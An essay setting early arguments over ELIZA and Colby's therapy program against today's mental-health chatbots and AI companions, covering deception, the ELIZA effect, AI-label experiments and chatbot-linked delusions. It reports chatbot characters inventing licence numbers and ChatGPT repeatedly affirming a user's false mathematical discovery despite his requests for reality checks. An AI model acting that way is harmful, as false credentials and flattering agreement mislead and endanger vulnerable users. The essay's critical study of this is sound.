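# Early arguments over computer therapists, tested against today's mental-health chatbots and AI companions

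## The first computer therapists and the people who argued about them

A computer therapist is a program that gives psychotherapy, or that people believe is giving it. Descriptions of the first two were published within weeks of each other. In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described ELIZA, which held typed conversations and could imitate a psychotherapist. In February Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, and two co-authors described a program they meant for patients. Weizenbaum and Colby had worked together for a time, but they fell out over who had invented what and whether a machine should do this work at all. Colby and those who agreed with him promised cheap, patient help for people who had none. Weizenbaum and other critics warned that such programs rely on an illusion, and that some work should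 be left to people.

For decades, people argued about computer therapists more capable than any that existed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, anyone with a phone has been able to talk to software that answers fluently on almost any subject, and many people talk to it about their troubles. We can now test the old claims against evidence, if we know which program each claim was about and what sort of claim it was.

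### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA for MIT's time-sharing system, which let many people use one large computer simultaneously from typewriters. The user typed a statement and hit carriage return twice, and the computer typed a reply. The program took sentences apart and reassembled them using a script, a separate file that listed the words to look for and the replies to build around them. Weizenbaum (1966) stressed that the script was data and not part of the program. Scripts in Welsh and German already existed.

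The DOCTOR script made ELIZA respond like a therapist in the tradition of the psychologist Carl Rogers, mostly reflecting the patient's words back. This style let the program work with almost no stored facts about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", nobody concludes that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Bilofsky's *ELIZA* (1981), the manual for a home-computer version, reprinted Weizenbaum's whole paper along with the script, so readers can work out the program's replies by hand.

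In the paper's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA handles the sentence like this:

1. It scans from left to right. "Well" is not in the dictionary of keywords. The scan then reaches a comma without having found a keyword, and the program deletes everything before the comma.
2. "My" is a keyword. The script puts "your" in its place, and "you" in place of "me". The text now runs "your boyfriend made you come here".
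3. Under "my" the script lists templates, which the program tries in order. The first calls for "your" followed at some point by a family word, such as "mother" or "wife". "Boyfriend" is not on the family list, so the match fails. The second template, (0 YOUR 0), accepts "your" with any number of words, or none, on either side. It fits, and it splits the text into an empty first piece, the word "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
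4. Each template has its own reply forms. The first one here is (YOUR 3), meaning "your" followed by the third piece. ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE" and marks the form as used, so the next sentence of the same shape will draw a different one, beginning "Why do you say your".

The program does not use the meaning of "boyfriend," so it would process "My lawnmower made me come here" in the same way.

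Many sentences contain more than one keyword, so the script ranks keywords to determine which one the program responds to. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who say it usually have somebody in mind, so the program asks who in particular. He conceded that the script, by including this small piece of psychology, held some information about the world in a loose sense. The amount was small, since the largest dictionary he had tried held about fifty keywords.

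When ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints either a stock phrase, such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully", or a sentence it saved earlier. Whenever "my" is the top-ranked keyword, the program builds a second sentence from the same input and stores it. Near the end of the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, so ELIZA prints the oldest sentence it has saved, a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come to the session. This looks like the cleverest moment in the exchange because the reply resembles a therapist connecting the end of the session to its beginning.

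That conversation is a demonstration and a poor guide to an ordinary session. Berry and Ciston (2024) found differing versions of it among Weizenbaum's papers in the MIT archive, some edited by hand. In a printout from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, and no mother is mentioned. They think Weizenbaum probably assembled the published text from several conversations.

The same archive held the original program, which had been out of view for half a century because copies displaced it. One programmer's Lisp imitation spread through universities over the network that became the internet, and in 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed another for home computers. Both used the therapist rules, so people came to think that ELIZA and its DOCTOR script were the same thing. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five versions of ELIZA and several other scripts, including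 one for teaching mathematics and another that parodied Richard Nixon. The recovered code differs from the published description in small ways, such as cutting a sentence at "but" as well as at commas and full stops. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes getting the original running again on a simulated IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum wrote it for.

### Two programs with different purposes

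Weizenbaum came to MIT after eight years as a systems engineer at General Electric, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum*. Accounts differ on what he wanted from ELIZA. A magazine article reposted by the digital mental-health network eMHIC calls the program a satire, and Weizenbaum himself later suggested the word "caricature". In 1966, however, he presented it as a tool for studying conversation between people and machines. He proposed experiments in which the subject believes that a person is typing in another room, while the investigator gradually makes the program worse to find out when the subject stops believing this.

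Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, takes this as the key to the whole project and argues that ELIZA was a research platform and DOCTOR an example to demonstrate it. He points to the title of Weizenbaum's paper and to an archived outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for a companion paper on understanding and misunderstanding. He also cites a short 1962 article on a program for the board game gomoku, in which Weizenbaum remarked that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time.

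The surviving scripts fit this reading less well. Hay (2024) compared the published DOCTOR script with two earlier drafts and saw a program getting steadily better at hiding its lack of understanding, "almost as if it was built without a plan". Weizenbaum himself listed this concealment among ELIZA's principal objectives up to then. Perhaps he came to the research purpose while building the program. He was clear that a better ELIZA would store what the user had told it, detect contradictions, and reveal the limits of its knowledge instead of hiding them.

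Colby had trained at Yale and practised psychiatry for twenty years, and since the 1950s he had wanted to use computers to treat the large majority of mentally ill people who never seek professional help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kenneth M. Colby; Psychiatrist Was Computer Therapy Pioneer* (2001). Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) announced their program in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, a five-page "preliminary communication". The program let people type whatever they wished, as ELIZA did, but its designers, unlike ELIZA's, intended it to do some of a psychotherapist's work for patients. They open their abstract, which the bibliography site Meta-Guide reproduces, by raising the issues of what the essential ingredients of individual therapy are and whether a computer method can be of any benefit at all. Later writers like to quote a less modest passage, in which they wrote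 that a computer system built for the purpose could handle "several hundred patients an hour". In the same passage, they wrote that the human therapist would help to design and run the system and "would not be replaced".

The two programs produced similar text but had different standards of success. Weizenbaum's succeeded if he learned from it how people make sense of a machine's replies, while Colby's had to make patients better. Nobody ever tested ELIZA in a clinic, and it is famous as the first computer therapist because of conversations that Weizenbaum never offered as treatment.

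### Who made DOCTOR

There are two conflicting accounts of the quarrel over credit. Pamela McCorduck, a writer who worked at Stanford in 1965 as assistant to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, tells it from Colby's side. *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, an excerpt from her memoir (McCorduck, 2020), presents Doctor as Colby's program. She writes that Weizenbaum accused Colby of ripping him off, claiming that Doctor was only a version of ELIZA. Colby objected strenuously. He said that the two had collaborated briefly, but that he had put real, if primitive, psychiatric skills into the program, which justified a new name. He added that he was trying to build something practical, while Weizenbaum had made no improvements to his toy. McCorduck suggests that Weizenbaum turned to moral objections perhaps because the accusation was getting him nowhere.

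She doesn't pretend to be a neutral witness. She agreed with Colby about machine therapy, and says her earlier history of AI made Weizenbaum her determined enemy.

Shrager treats DOCTOR throughout as Weizenbaum's own script and Colby as an early adviser. He quotes the acknowledgement in Weizenbaum's 1963 paper on SLIP, the set of programming functions Weizenbaum later used to build ELIZA. In it, Weizenbaum thanks Colby for "continuing and generous advice and support". So the two did collaborate, and Weizenbaum acknowledged it in print before they fell out.

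The memoir looks shaky on two side issues. McCorduck calls SLIP a dialect of Lisp, which was then the up-and-coming language of AI research. Shrager shows that Weizenbaum designed SLIP to extend Fortran, an ordinary programming language, and that he used the 1963 paper to chide people who had grown too fervent about the other approach. McCorduck also mentions "similar work" at Massachusetts General Hospital as a sign that others shared Colby's hopes. She may mean the ELIZA research there, but the hospital's psychiatrists were using the program to study how two parties communicate. In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum told McCorduck that these doctors were cautious about using ELIZA in psychiatric settings and had helped him hold off other psychiatrists, including Colby, whom he called "instant converts".

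The best evidence on the script is the printout that Hay examined, which contains ELIZA's code as of March 1965, ten months before publication, and the two drafts of the therapist rules. Most of the drafts' keywords and many of their replies reappear in the published DOCTOR, so Weizenbaum almost certainly wrote the published script. The printout doesn't show who named it, because the drafts carry only tape numbers. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, wrote that this member of the ELIZA family "has come to be known as DOCTOR" without saying who first called it that. The printout also can't show how much Colby's 1966 program drew on ELIZA. That would require comparing the two programs, which neither McCorduck nor Shrager does. It is clearest to use "DOCTOR" only for Weizenbaum's script and to refer to the other as "Colby's program".

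Others soon joined the larger argument. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led the Stanford laboratory that housed Colby's project, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist and Nobel laureate, also reviewed the book. Warner Slack, a physician, and John Greist, a psychiatrist, came to the subject through programs that interviewed patients. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, studied how people understand the machines they talk to. She wrote about what became known as the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to respond to a program as if it understood, even when they know how simple it is.

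### From free conversation to structured programs

Slack and Greist had started with a more modest problem than therapy, which was that doctors forget to ask things. In Psychiatric Times' *Physician Fills Niche With Self-Administered Psychotherapy Programs*, Greist said that he kept leaving out important questions and that his wording changed the answers he got. A program that asks everyone the same questions in the same words avoids both problems. It doesn't need to understand language, because patients can pick their answers from a list. Slack published a computer system for taking medical histories in the same year as ELIZA.

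Treatment programs changed in the same way, and by the 1980s many offered lessons, exercises and questions with fixed answers. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a short treatment that teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, suited this format because it already used steps and homework. MORTON, a program Greist worked on, delivered CBT to depressed patients. Meanwhile, free conversation with computers lost favour in clinics. A popular account preserved by Atari Archives discusses ELIZA under the heading "A False Start". Bilofsky, who sold his version of ELIZA to hobbyists in 1981, told buyers in a notice marked "IMPORTANT" that it was "not a 'computer psychiatrist'". *The Inhuman Computer / the Too-Human Psychotherapist*, a 1987 paper, found it understandable that therapists rejected programs that conversed in ordinary language, and noted that for twenty years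 therapists had also been reporting success with other kinds of programs.

Colby kept free typing in Overcoming Depression, a program he wrote with his son Peter. It combined a written course in cognitive therapy with a space where users could type anything. It cost $200, sold thousands of copies, and was used by the US Navy and the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, among others. The conversational half was its weak point. When the columnist Lawrence Magid tried it in 1990, he typed that he thought he would feel better if he were thin, and the program responded, "Why are you thin?" It had probably matched the words around "thin" and dropped the "if", much as ELIZA's templates would. Colby replied that users even liked the mistakes, because patients can laugh at a program in a way they can't laugh at a doctor. In his late paper *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*,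 he still described himself as "a psychiatrist interested in using computer programs to conduct psychotherapy".

The move to fixed answers affects how the older evidence should be read, because most of the favourable clinical results from the last decades of the twentieth century concern programs that barely conversed. The fiercest objections had been to programs that did little except converse.

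### Today's products, and how a language model differs from ELIZA

Conversational programs have since returned in three types of product. A mental-health chatbot is built to relieve psychological symptoms. Woebot, which used CBT techniques for depression, was an early example. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers a friend, partner or character to talk to. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, helps with many tasks, like writing code and planning meals, and many people also use it for emotional support.

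A program's type depends on what its maker offers it as. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce is using a general assistant, even if they could have had the same conversation on a companion app. Colby's program was a forerunner of the mental-health chatbot. DOCTOR is more like the general assistant, because people such as Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room, brought personal matters to it even though he had built it for something else.

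Most current products of all three types run on a language model. *The Limits of Computation* notes that many people consider ELIZA the precursor of such generative AI, which is fair as cultural history, but a language model works differently and has no script. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until it predicts well how passages in an enormous body of text continue, then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies. To answer, the model takes in the conversation so far, calculates how likely each possible next fragment of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. It can draw on something the user mentioned an hour earlier, whereas ELIZA discarded nearly everything the user typed. Weizenbaum thought ELIZA should one day be able to infer that a man who says he is unmarried and later speaks of his wife is widowed or divorced,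 or perhaps confused. Current models routinely draw such inferences. Shrager wrote in 2024 that language models become essentially as lost as ELIZA once a user changes direction or refers back to earlier conversation, but that description is no longer fair. However, Weizenbaum could identify the rule behind any reply that DOCTOR gave, and nobody can do that for a language model.

Old objections to ELIZA do not automatically apply to today's chatbots. The objection that the program only matches keywords was true of ELIZA but is false of ChatGPT, while the objection that it has never had a mother is true of both. Anyone making such an argument therefore has to specify which property of the machine it depends on.

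### How evidence can bear on an old claim

The claims differ in what evidence could count for or against them. Some are forecasts. Colby predicted that as health insurers cut their fees for therapy, many therapists would use programs to see several patients an hour instead of one. Checking this means looking at what therapists do. But the old forecasts seldom carry a date, so a defender can always say they haven't come true yet. That defense gets weaker as programs improve. Programs have been able to converse for some years now, so a forecast that depended only on that should already have come true.

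Conditional claims have the form "if people use a program in this way, then that will follow". The 1966 claim that a purpose-built system could handle several hundred patients an hour is one of these. Readers often take it for a forecast, but it leaves open whether anyone would build such a system. Weizenbaum's warning of the same year is also conditional. He had seen how easily a program creates the illusion of understanding, and he feared that people under that illusion would trust the machine's judgement.

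An investigator can test a conditional claim only when the condition holds and the comparison is the right one. A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list can show that the chatbot is better than waiting, but not whether it is as good as a therapist. A companion app whose makers want customers to stay may have different effects from either. Supporters can also say that a program that failed was not the kind they had in mind, and critics can say the same of one that succeeded. Holding each writer to the conditions he wrote down guards against this.

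Weizenbaum held that humans, not machines, should listen to other people's troubles. This was a moral claim about what people ought to do, so no trial could prove him wrong. Evidence can still test the factual assumptions behind a moral claim. A finding that machine therapy does not harm patients would refute an objection based on harm, but not one based on the belief that people owe it to one another to listen.

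In practice, the disputants mixed factual claims with value judgements. By McCorduck's account, Colby argued that patients in state hospitals saw a therapist perhaps once a month if they were lucky, and that an artificial therapist, whatever its drawbacks, was better than that. The first half is a claim about American hospitals in the 1960s, which a historian could check. The second half combines a claim that patients would fare better if they used the program than if they were left as they were, which a randomised trial could test, with a judgement that the drawbacks were worth accepting. Weizenbaum could have accepted both factual claims and still rejected the judgement.

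## Deception: responding to a program as if it understood

Weizenbaum's moral objection to computer therapists relied on the factual claim that people who talk to such a program are under an illusion. In *My first published criticism of the computer industry*, Bryant recalls writing a magazine item in 1978 to publicise what he saw as the main point of Weizenbaum's 1976 book, that "automated psychiatry" is deceptive.

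People use "deception" to mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often useless for another. The crudest is a false statement, as when an unlicensed program displays "I am a licensed therapist." A designer can also invite a false belief without stating anything false, for instance by making the program pause and show moving dots, as if somebody were typing. A user can hold a false belief whatever the designer intended, such as that a person is answering or that the program knows what a boyfriend is. Finally, a user can respond as if the program understood without believing that it does, much as people cry over characters in a film. That response involves no false belief, so it is odd to call the person deceived.

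The usual definitions of the ELIZA effect don't clearly separate believing that a program understands from responding as if it did. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes two of them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote of people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, which sounds like a belief. Turkle wrote of a tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are". This is behaviour, and people can treat a program this way without believing it is intelligent.

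### What Weizenbaum saw

The only sentence about false belief in Weizenbaum's 1966 paper says that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many subjects there were, how many others were not hard to convince, or what any of them had been told beforehand. The sentence appears within his proposal for experiments that would pretend a person was typing in another room. If the subjects who were hard to convince had been told a similar story, the investigator's false statement caused their belief and the script only sustained it.

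A year later Weizenbaum described how a first session with DOCTOR began. Users were told to imagine they had a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and under no circumstances to leave the role. When they did leave it, the program's replies quickly got worse. These users responded to the program as if it understood because they had been asked to, so the way they talked to it is weak evidence of what they believed about it.

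The story of Weizenbaum's secretary first appeared in the same paper. She had watched him work on the program over a long period, and one day she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He wrote that she of course knew she was talking to a machine. He thought the episode showed how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding".

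The story doesn't show that she was deceived. She knew that no person was answering. She may have thought the program understood her, but her request for privacy doesn't establish that. Her employer was watching her type, and people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking the diary is listening. The story does support the claim that she responded as if the program understood her, because she knew exactly what it was and still became absorbed enough, within a few lines, to type something she didn't want her boss to read.

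Weizenbaum's staff and students apparently also confided in ELIZA and wanted to be alone with it, according to a report by Turkle cited in Confluence, a New York University publication. Later writers often merge the secretary with the "young lady" of the published sample conversation. Berry and Ciston wondered for a time whether she was a composite or a running joke at MIT, but in August 2024 they added that they were fairly sure of her name.

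By 1976 Weizenbaum's language had become harsher. In a passage that Berry and Ciston quote from *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that he had been startled by how "unequivocally" people anthropomorphised the program, and that very short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is a strong claim about false belief, but his example was the secretary, who, as he repeated in the book, surely knew that it was merely a computer program.

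The historian Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("aged badly"), complains that Weizenbaum never supplied evidence for the delusion claim. He also finds Weizenbaum's surprise slightly feigned, since Weizenbaum had built the program as a deceptive parody of a therapist. The first criticism is fair, and the second is partly fair because DOCTOR was designed to hide its failures.

But by 1967 Weizenbaum had written a new version of ELIZA, with a script for calculations that showed the gaps in its understanding. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the program printed that it was assuming a ball is a circle and asked whether to go on. The user typed no, and it tried a sphere. This contrast gives a useful test for deceptive design, which is whether a program hides its failures. Hiding them leads the user to believe, wrongly, that the program understood what they wrote, which a friendly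 name or a warm tone need not do.

### The argument, and where the replies strike it

Weizenbaum never laid out the case from deception in steps, but it seems to need five:

1. The program does not understand the person using it.
2. Its replies lead people to respond as if it did.
3. People who respond in this way believe that it understands them.
4. The comfort they get depends on that belief.
5. It is wrong to offer, as treatment, comfort that lasts only as long as the patient believes something false.

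Step 1 was true of ELIZA, but people disagree about whether it is true of language models. Hardly anyone disputes step 2, so whether the argument succeeds depends on steps 3 and 4.

The reply associated with Colby disputes step 3 on the grounds that a user who knows the therapist is a program is not deceived. Ford's *Ethical and professional issues in computer-assisted therapy* lists it among the retorts to Weizenbaum that Colby published in 1980 and 1986.

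This removes the belief that a person is answering. It does much less to correct the belief that the program understands, because people can know they are using software and still be wrong about what it does. Knowing where the software came from may even make the error worse. Sarasin quotes a passage from Weizenbaum's 1976 book about an imagined subject who knows that a university professor built ELIZA. To that subject, the program wears the magic cloak of science, and he can credit it with all of science's powers. The same applies to people who know that ChatGPT is a machine but have no idea how far to trust it.

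Some of today's users do hold such beliefs. When Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans about ChatGPT, about two thirds attributed at least some capacity for experience to it. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) compared regular users of companion chatbots with people who did not use them. In both groups, those who saw the chatbots as more conscious and humanlike also thought better of them and reported or expected more social benefit. This is a correlation, and people may come to see a mind in a chatbot because it has helped them. Still, Colby's reply cannot cover everyone. These people knew they were dealing with a chatbot, but if the chatbot has no inner life, many of them were mistaken about it anyway.

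A different reply is that users play along. Turkle watched students use ELIZA at MIT in the 1970s. In *Alone Together* (2011), she described how they phrased things so that the program could give a lifelike answer, which she called complicity. A person who steers around a program's weak spots must know that it has them. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* reports that Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, similarly thinks of these conversations as a kind of play. In a comment under the episode, a reader recalls finding ELIZA on a school computer in 1983. Part of the reader knew that someone had programmed it, but "it really felt like I was talking to my computer".

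Turkle's later work makes this reply harder to rely on. For two decades she had compared the computer to a Rorschach inkblot test, in which people see what they bring to it. In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture* (2004), she wrote that the comparison breaks down for machines that ask for affection. A child has to imagine that a rag doll wants a hug, but a digital doll cries inconsolably or plays the words "Hug me!" Children she interviewed about Furbies, which are furry talking toys, called them "sort of alive" and explained this by how they felt about the toy and how it might feel about them. One five-year-old said, "Well, I love it," though it's hard to tell how much a child that age believes and how much is playing along.

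Critics of current products build on the same point. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* compares humanlike replies to "dark patterns", the interface tricks that manipulate customers, and asks developers to make all chatbots less human by default. *Tool or Companion* blames design choices that evoke personality and warmth and so exploit a basic human bias. Both are right that makers choose these features. But Woebot had a robot avatar, and its makers never tried to pass it off as a person. Darcy says her team noticed right away that users formed emotional connections with it anyway. If an openly mechanical program has this effect, removing the human touches will not stop people from responding as if the program understood, though it might remove some of their false beliefs.

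### What an AI label does to feeling heard

Step 4 implies that if the comfort depends on a false belief, it should disappear when people learn the truth. Experimenters can test part of this by keeping a message the same and changing what they tell people about its author.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation of their own, gave them a response written by either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat, and had them rate how far it made them feel heard. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that Bing Chat's responses did better than the human ones when participants thought a person had written them. Labelling the responses as AI reduced this advantage. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) also found that people rated replies as less empathic when they thought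 the replies came from AI, mostly because they no longer saw shared feeling or care in them. Given the choice, participants would rather wait considerably longer for a human reply than take an AI reply at once.

Festor and colleagues' own two experiments found little of this. For the first they took 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, choosing those that earlier readers had found most human. They told each participant that the advice came from people, or that it came from AI, or nothing at all. Each participant rated five pieces from 1 to 5 on several statements. One was that they would be satisfied with the advice, and another was that the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations". The averages for the 641 people in the final sample were:

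| Rating and true author | Told "human" | Told nothing | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, human-written | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction, GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| Similar emotions, human-written | 3.46 | 3.47 | 3.31 |
| Similar emotions, GPT-4 | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.23 |

Readers were more satisfied with GPT-4's advice under every label. The AI label lowered its score by about a fifth of a point, but the overall effect of the label missed the researchers' strict significance threshold of .01 (p = .038). A second experiment, with 500 people and no unlabelled condition, again gave limited evidence of a penalty for the AI label.

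The studies may disagree because they put participants in different positions. In the experiments by Yin's and Rubin's teams, participants had described their own distress to a person or a program. Festor's participants judged advice meant for a stranger, so they had no sense of being heard that a label could weaken. The experiments involving people's own troubles are the better guide to therapy.

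The bottom right-hand figure in the table is a small measurement of the ELIZA effect. People who had read GPT-4's words, and knew it, still leaned slightly towards agreeing that the author seemed to have felt or lived through something similar. This shows how little a correct label changes the impression a text makes. It doesn't prove that readers held a false belief, because the item is only about how the author "seems" and GPT-4 had been instructed to sound human.

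So step 4 is partly right. Some of the comfort in a supportive message depends on thinking that a person wrote it, and people lose that comfort when they learn otherwise. The rest remains even when they know a machine wrote the message, so it doesn't depend on a mistake about the author. A defender of Colby can accept this result, because informed users of a computer therapist only ever received the comfort that remains. None of these experiments tested the other belief, that the machine itself understands. To test it, an experimenter would have to change what people think a language model is, which is much harder than changing the label on a message.

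*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, a 2026 paper by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht cited in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), states its finding in its title. This choice would be irrational if people only wanted well-made sentences, but it makes sense if they also want somebody to have taken the trouble.

### Koko and the borrowed voice

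Koko is an online service that passes short anonymous messages between people in distress and other users who volunteer to answer them. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft a reply and then decide whether to send it. Morris wrote that, across about 30,000 messages, recipients rated the machine-assisted replies significantly higher than those that people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko still withdrew the feature. Morris said "it didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, because simulated empathy feels "weird, empty".

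Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris answered that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it was live. If so, no one made a false statement, but users could still have a false belief about a particular message. Someone who knows that some volunteers use a drafting tool will still naturally assume that a stranger wrote the three kind sentences they receive. Colby's reply holds only if the user knows what is answering at the moment it answers, and a general announcement may not ensure that.

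Morris's thread is an announcement, not a study, and it gave no figures for what happened after people learned that a machine was involved. It agrees with the label experiments and adds a point they leave out. On a peer-support service, a message is partly evidence that another person cared enough to write it, and that evidence is gone when a model does the writing, even if the words are the same. A mental-health chatbot that presents itself as software never offers this evidence, so on this point it is more honest than a human volunteer using a drafting tool.

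### Characters that claim a licence

In April 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported on therapist characters that users had made with Meta's chatbot tools on Instagram. When the reporter, Samantha Cole, asked about their credentials, they gave made-up licence numbers and described training and practices that did not exist. Character.AI has also hosted many characters with "therapist" or "psychologist" in their names.

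These false statements are the plainest form of deception, even if no one intended them. A user describes a therapist character, and a model trained to stay in character continues the text plausibly, which can include claiming a licence because a therapist in a story would have one.

The companies' defence is that this is fiction and that they say so. Character.AI displays a standing notice telling users that the character is not a real person and that they should treat everything it says as made up. For many conversations that is a good defence. An actor who plays a doctor isn't lying to the audience. But if an audience member feels ill, stops the play and asks for a doctor, they are no longer taking part in the fiction, and the actor should drop the role. A user who asks a chatbot for its licence number may also have stepped out of the fiction, but the software can't reliably tell and answers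 in character.

The appeal to as-if responses fails for a pretend licence. A person can get some real comfort from pretend sympathy, but a pretend licence protects nobody, because a licence is useful only as assurance that someone has examined the therapist's competence and can revoke the licence. Anyone who relies on a pretend one believes something false and may act on that belief, for example by following advice on medication.

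### People who know and still feel understood

In 2023 OpenAI's head of safety posted about an emotional conversation on stress and work-life balance that she had just had with ChatGPT's new voice mode. She "felt heard & warm", and guessed that therapy was probably like this. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* treats the post as ripe for satire. Few people were better informed about what they were talking to, so if she was deceived, no disclosure could be enough to prevent deception.

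Interviews suggest that ordinary users manage the same combination. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants described the empathy they perceived as programmed imitation. Most said that, unlike an empathetic human, the chatbot did not resonate with another person's feelings or care about them, but they did not dismiss the other parts of its empathy. One participant explained that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in the empathy, which makes it a little more comforting.

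That remark doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual positions. The speaker has no settled false belief, but makes some effort to pretend and benefits from it. If there is any deception here, the speaker is doing it, knowingly and for a purpose. One could still object that the comfort is thin or that the speaker deserves better, but those objections are separate from deception and need their own arguments.

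### Do reminders help?

According to WUWM (2026), New York and California are among the states that want companies to remind users that a chatbot is not real. Such reminders address only the mistaken belief that somebody is there, so they correct nothing for users who don't believe that.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo made this objection in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they doubt that compulsory reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to, and think reminders could further distress people who are already isolated. They want companies to word and time reminders carefully, not abandon them.

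Their paper makes an argument and reports no trial. They ask other researchers to find out how reminders affect the growth of emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). The claim that reminders reduce attachment and the claim that they cause distress therefore both still need a direct test. It would not be hard to randomly assign companion-app users to frequent, occasional or no reminders and measure their attachment, loneliness and distress over some weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has already randomised people to use a companion chatbot and followed them over time, but it studied chatbot use rather than reminders.

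The label experiments are the nearest thing to evidence for now, but one label on one message from a stranger is very different from the hundredth reminder that a companion of two years is a program. If their result carries over, a reminder will make people feel somewhat less heard. Legislators presumably hope for that effect, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear it. The same effect may well be good for someone who is drifting away from friends and bad for someone who has none.

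Getting people to absorb a notice is also a problem. Festor's team told participants three times during a nine-minute task what they were reading, and at the end 288 of 931 could not correctly recall their instructions. The group with the AI label kept the most members, so people probably remembered that message best, but the task was short and participants were paid to concentrate. A writer on the Oxford Uehiro blog doubts that a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protects people much, and thinks that even better-designed warnings may fail against such a deep human tendency.

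### Delusions in the clinical sense

Since 2023 doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Weizenbaum used "delusional thinking" more loosely, for ordinary people who treat a program as a person, so these reports don't prove him right. In psychiatry a delusion is a false belief that someone holds with great conviction and keeps despite clear evidence against it, and the secretary had no such belief.

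Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a case from a San Francisco hospital. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself that she could reach through a chatbot. The chatbot's early replies included some cautions, but its later replies included assurances that she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so nobody can say how much the chatbot added.

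*The New York Times* reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He became convinced that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming uses. He asked it for a reality check more than fifty times, and each time it reassured him. He gave up the idea after another chatbot, Google's Gemini, replied that it was very unlikely. Because he gave up the belief after a second opinion, it may not have been a delusion in the strict sense, but it did him a lot of harm.

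It is unclear how often such things happen. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be more than half a million of its 800 million weekly users. But any group that large will include some people with psychosis. The estimate is based on signs of illness in conversations, and neither it nor individual case reports can show whether a chatbot made someone ill or the person was already ill.

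The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested a mechanism in a 2023 editorial, before most of the reports appeared. The conversation feels so real that users have the impression of talking to a person, even though they know they are not. He thought this conflict might feed delusions in people already prone to psychosis. If he is right, responding to a program as if it understood, though harmless for most people, is a risk for a few, and reminding them that the bot is a machine would not remove the risk, because they already know that.

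These cases fit Weizenbaum's 1976 sentence badly, because he wrote of very short exposures and quite normal people, while the reports mostly concern weeks of heavy use, often by someone with another risk factor. His 1966 warning that people would trust a machine's judgement fits them much better. Brooks trusted ChatGPT as a competent judge of mathematics, though he never thought it was human, and it kept agreeing with him. DOCTOR could not have done that to anyone, since it would have replied to a theory like his by asking why he thought so.

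## Whether people speak more freely to a machine

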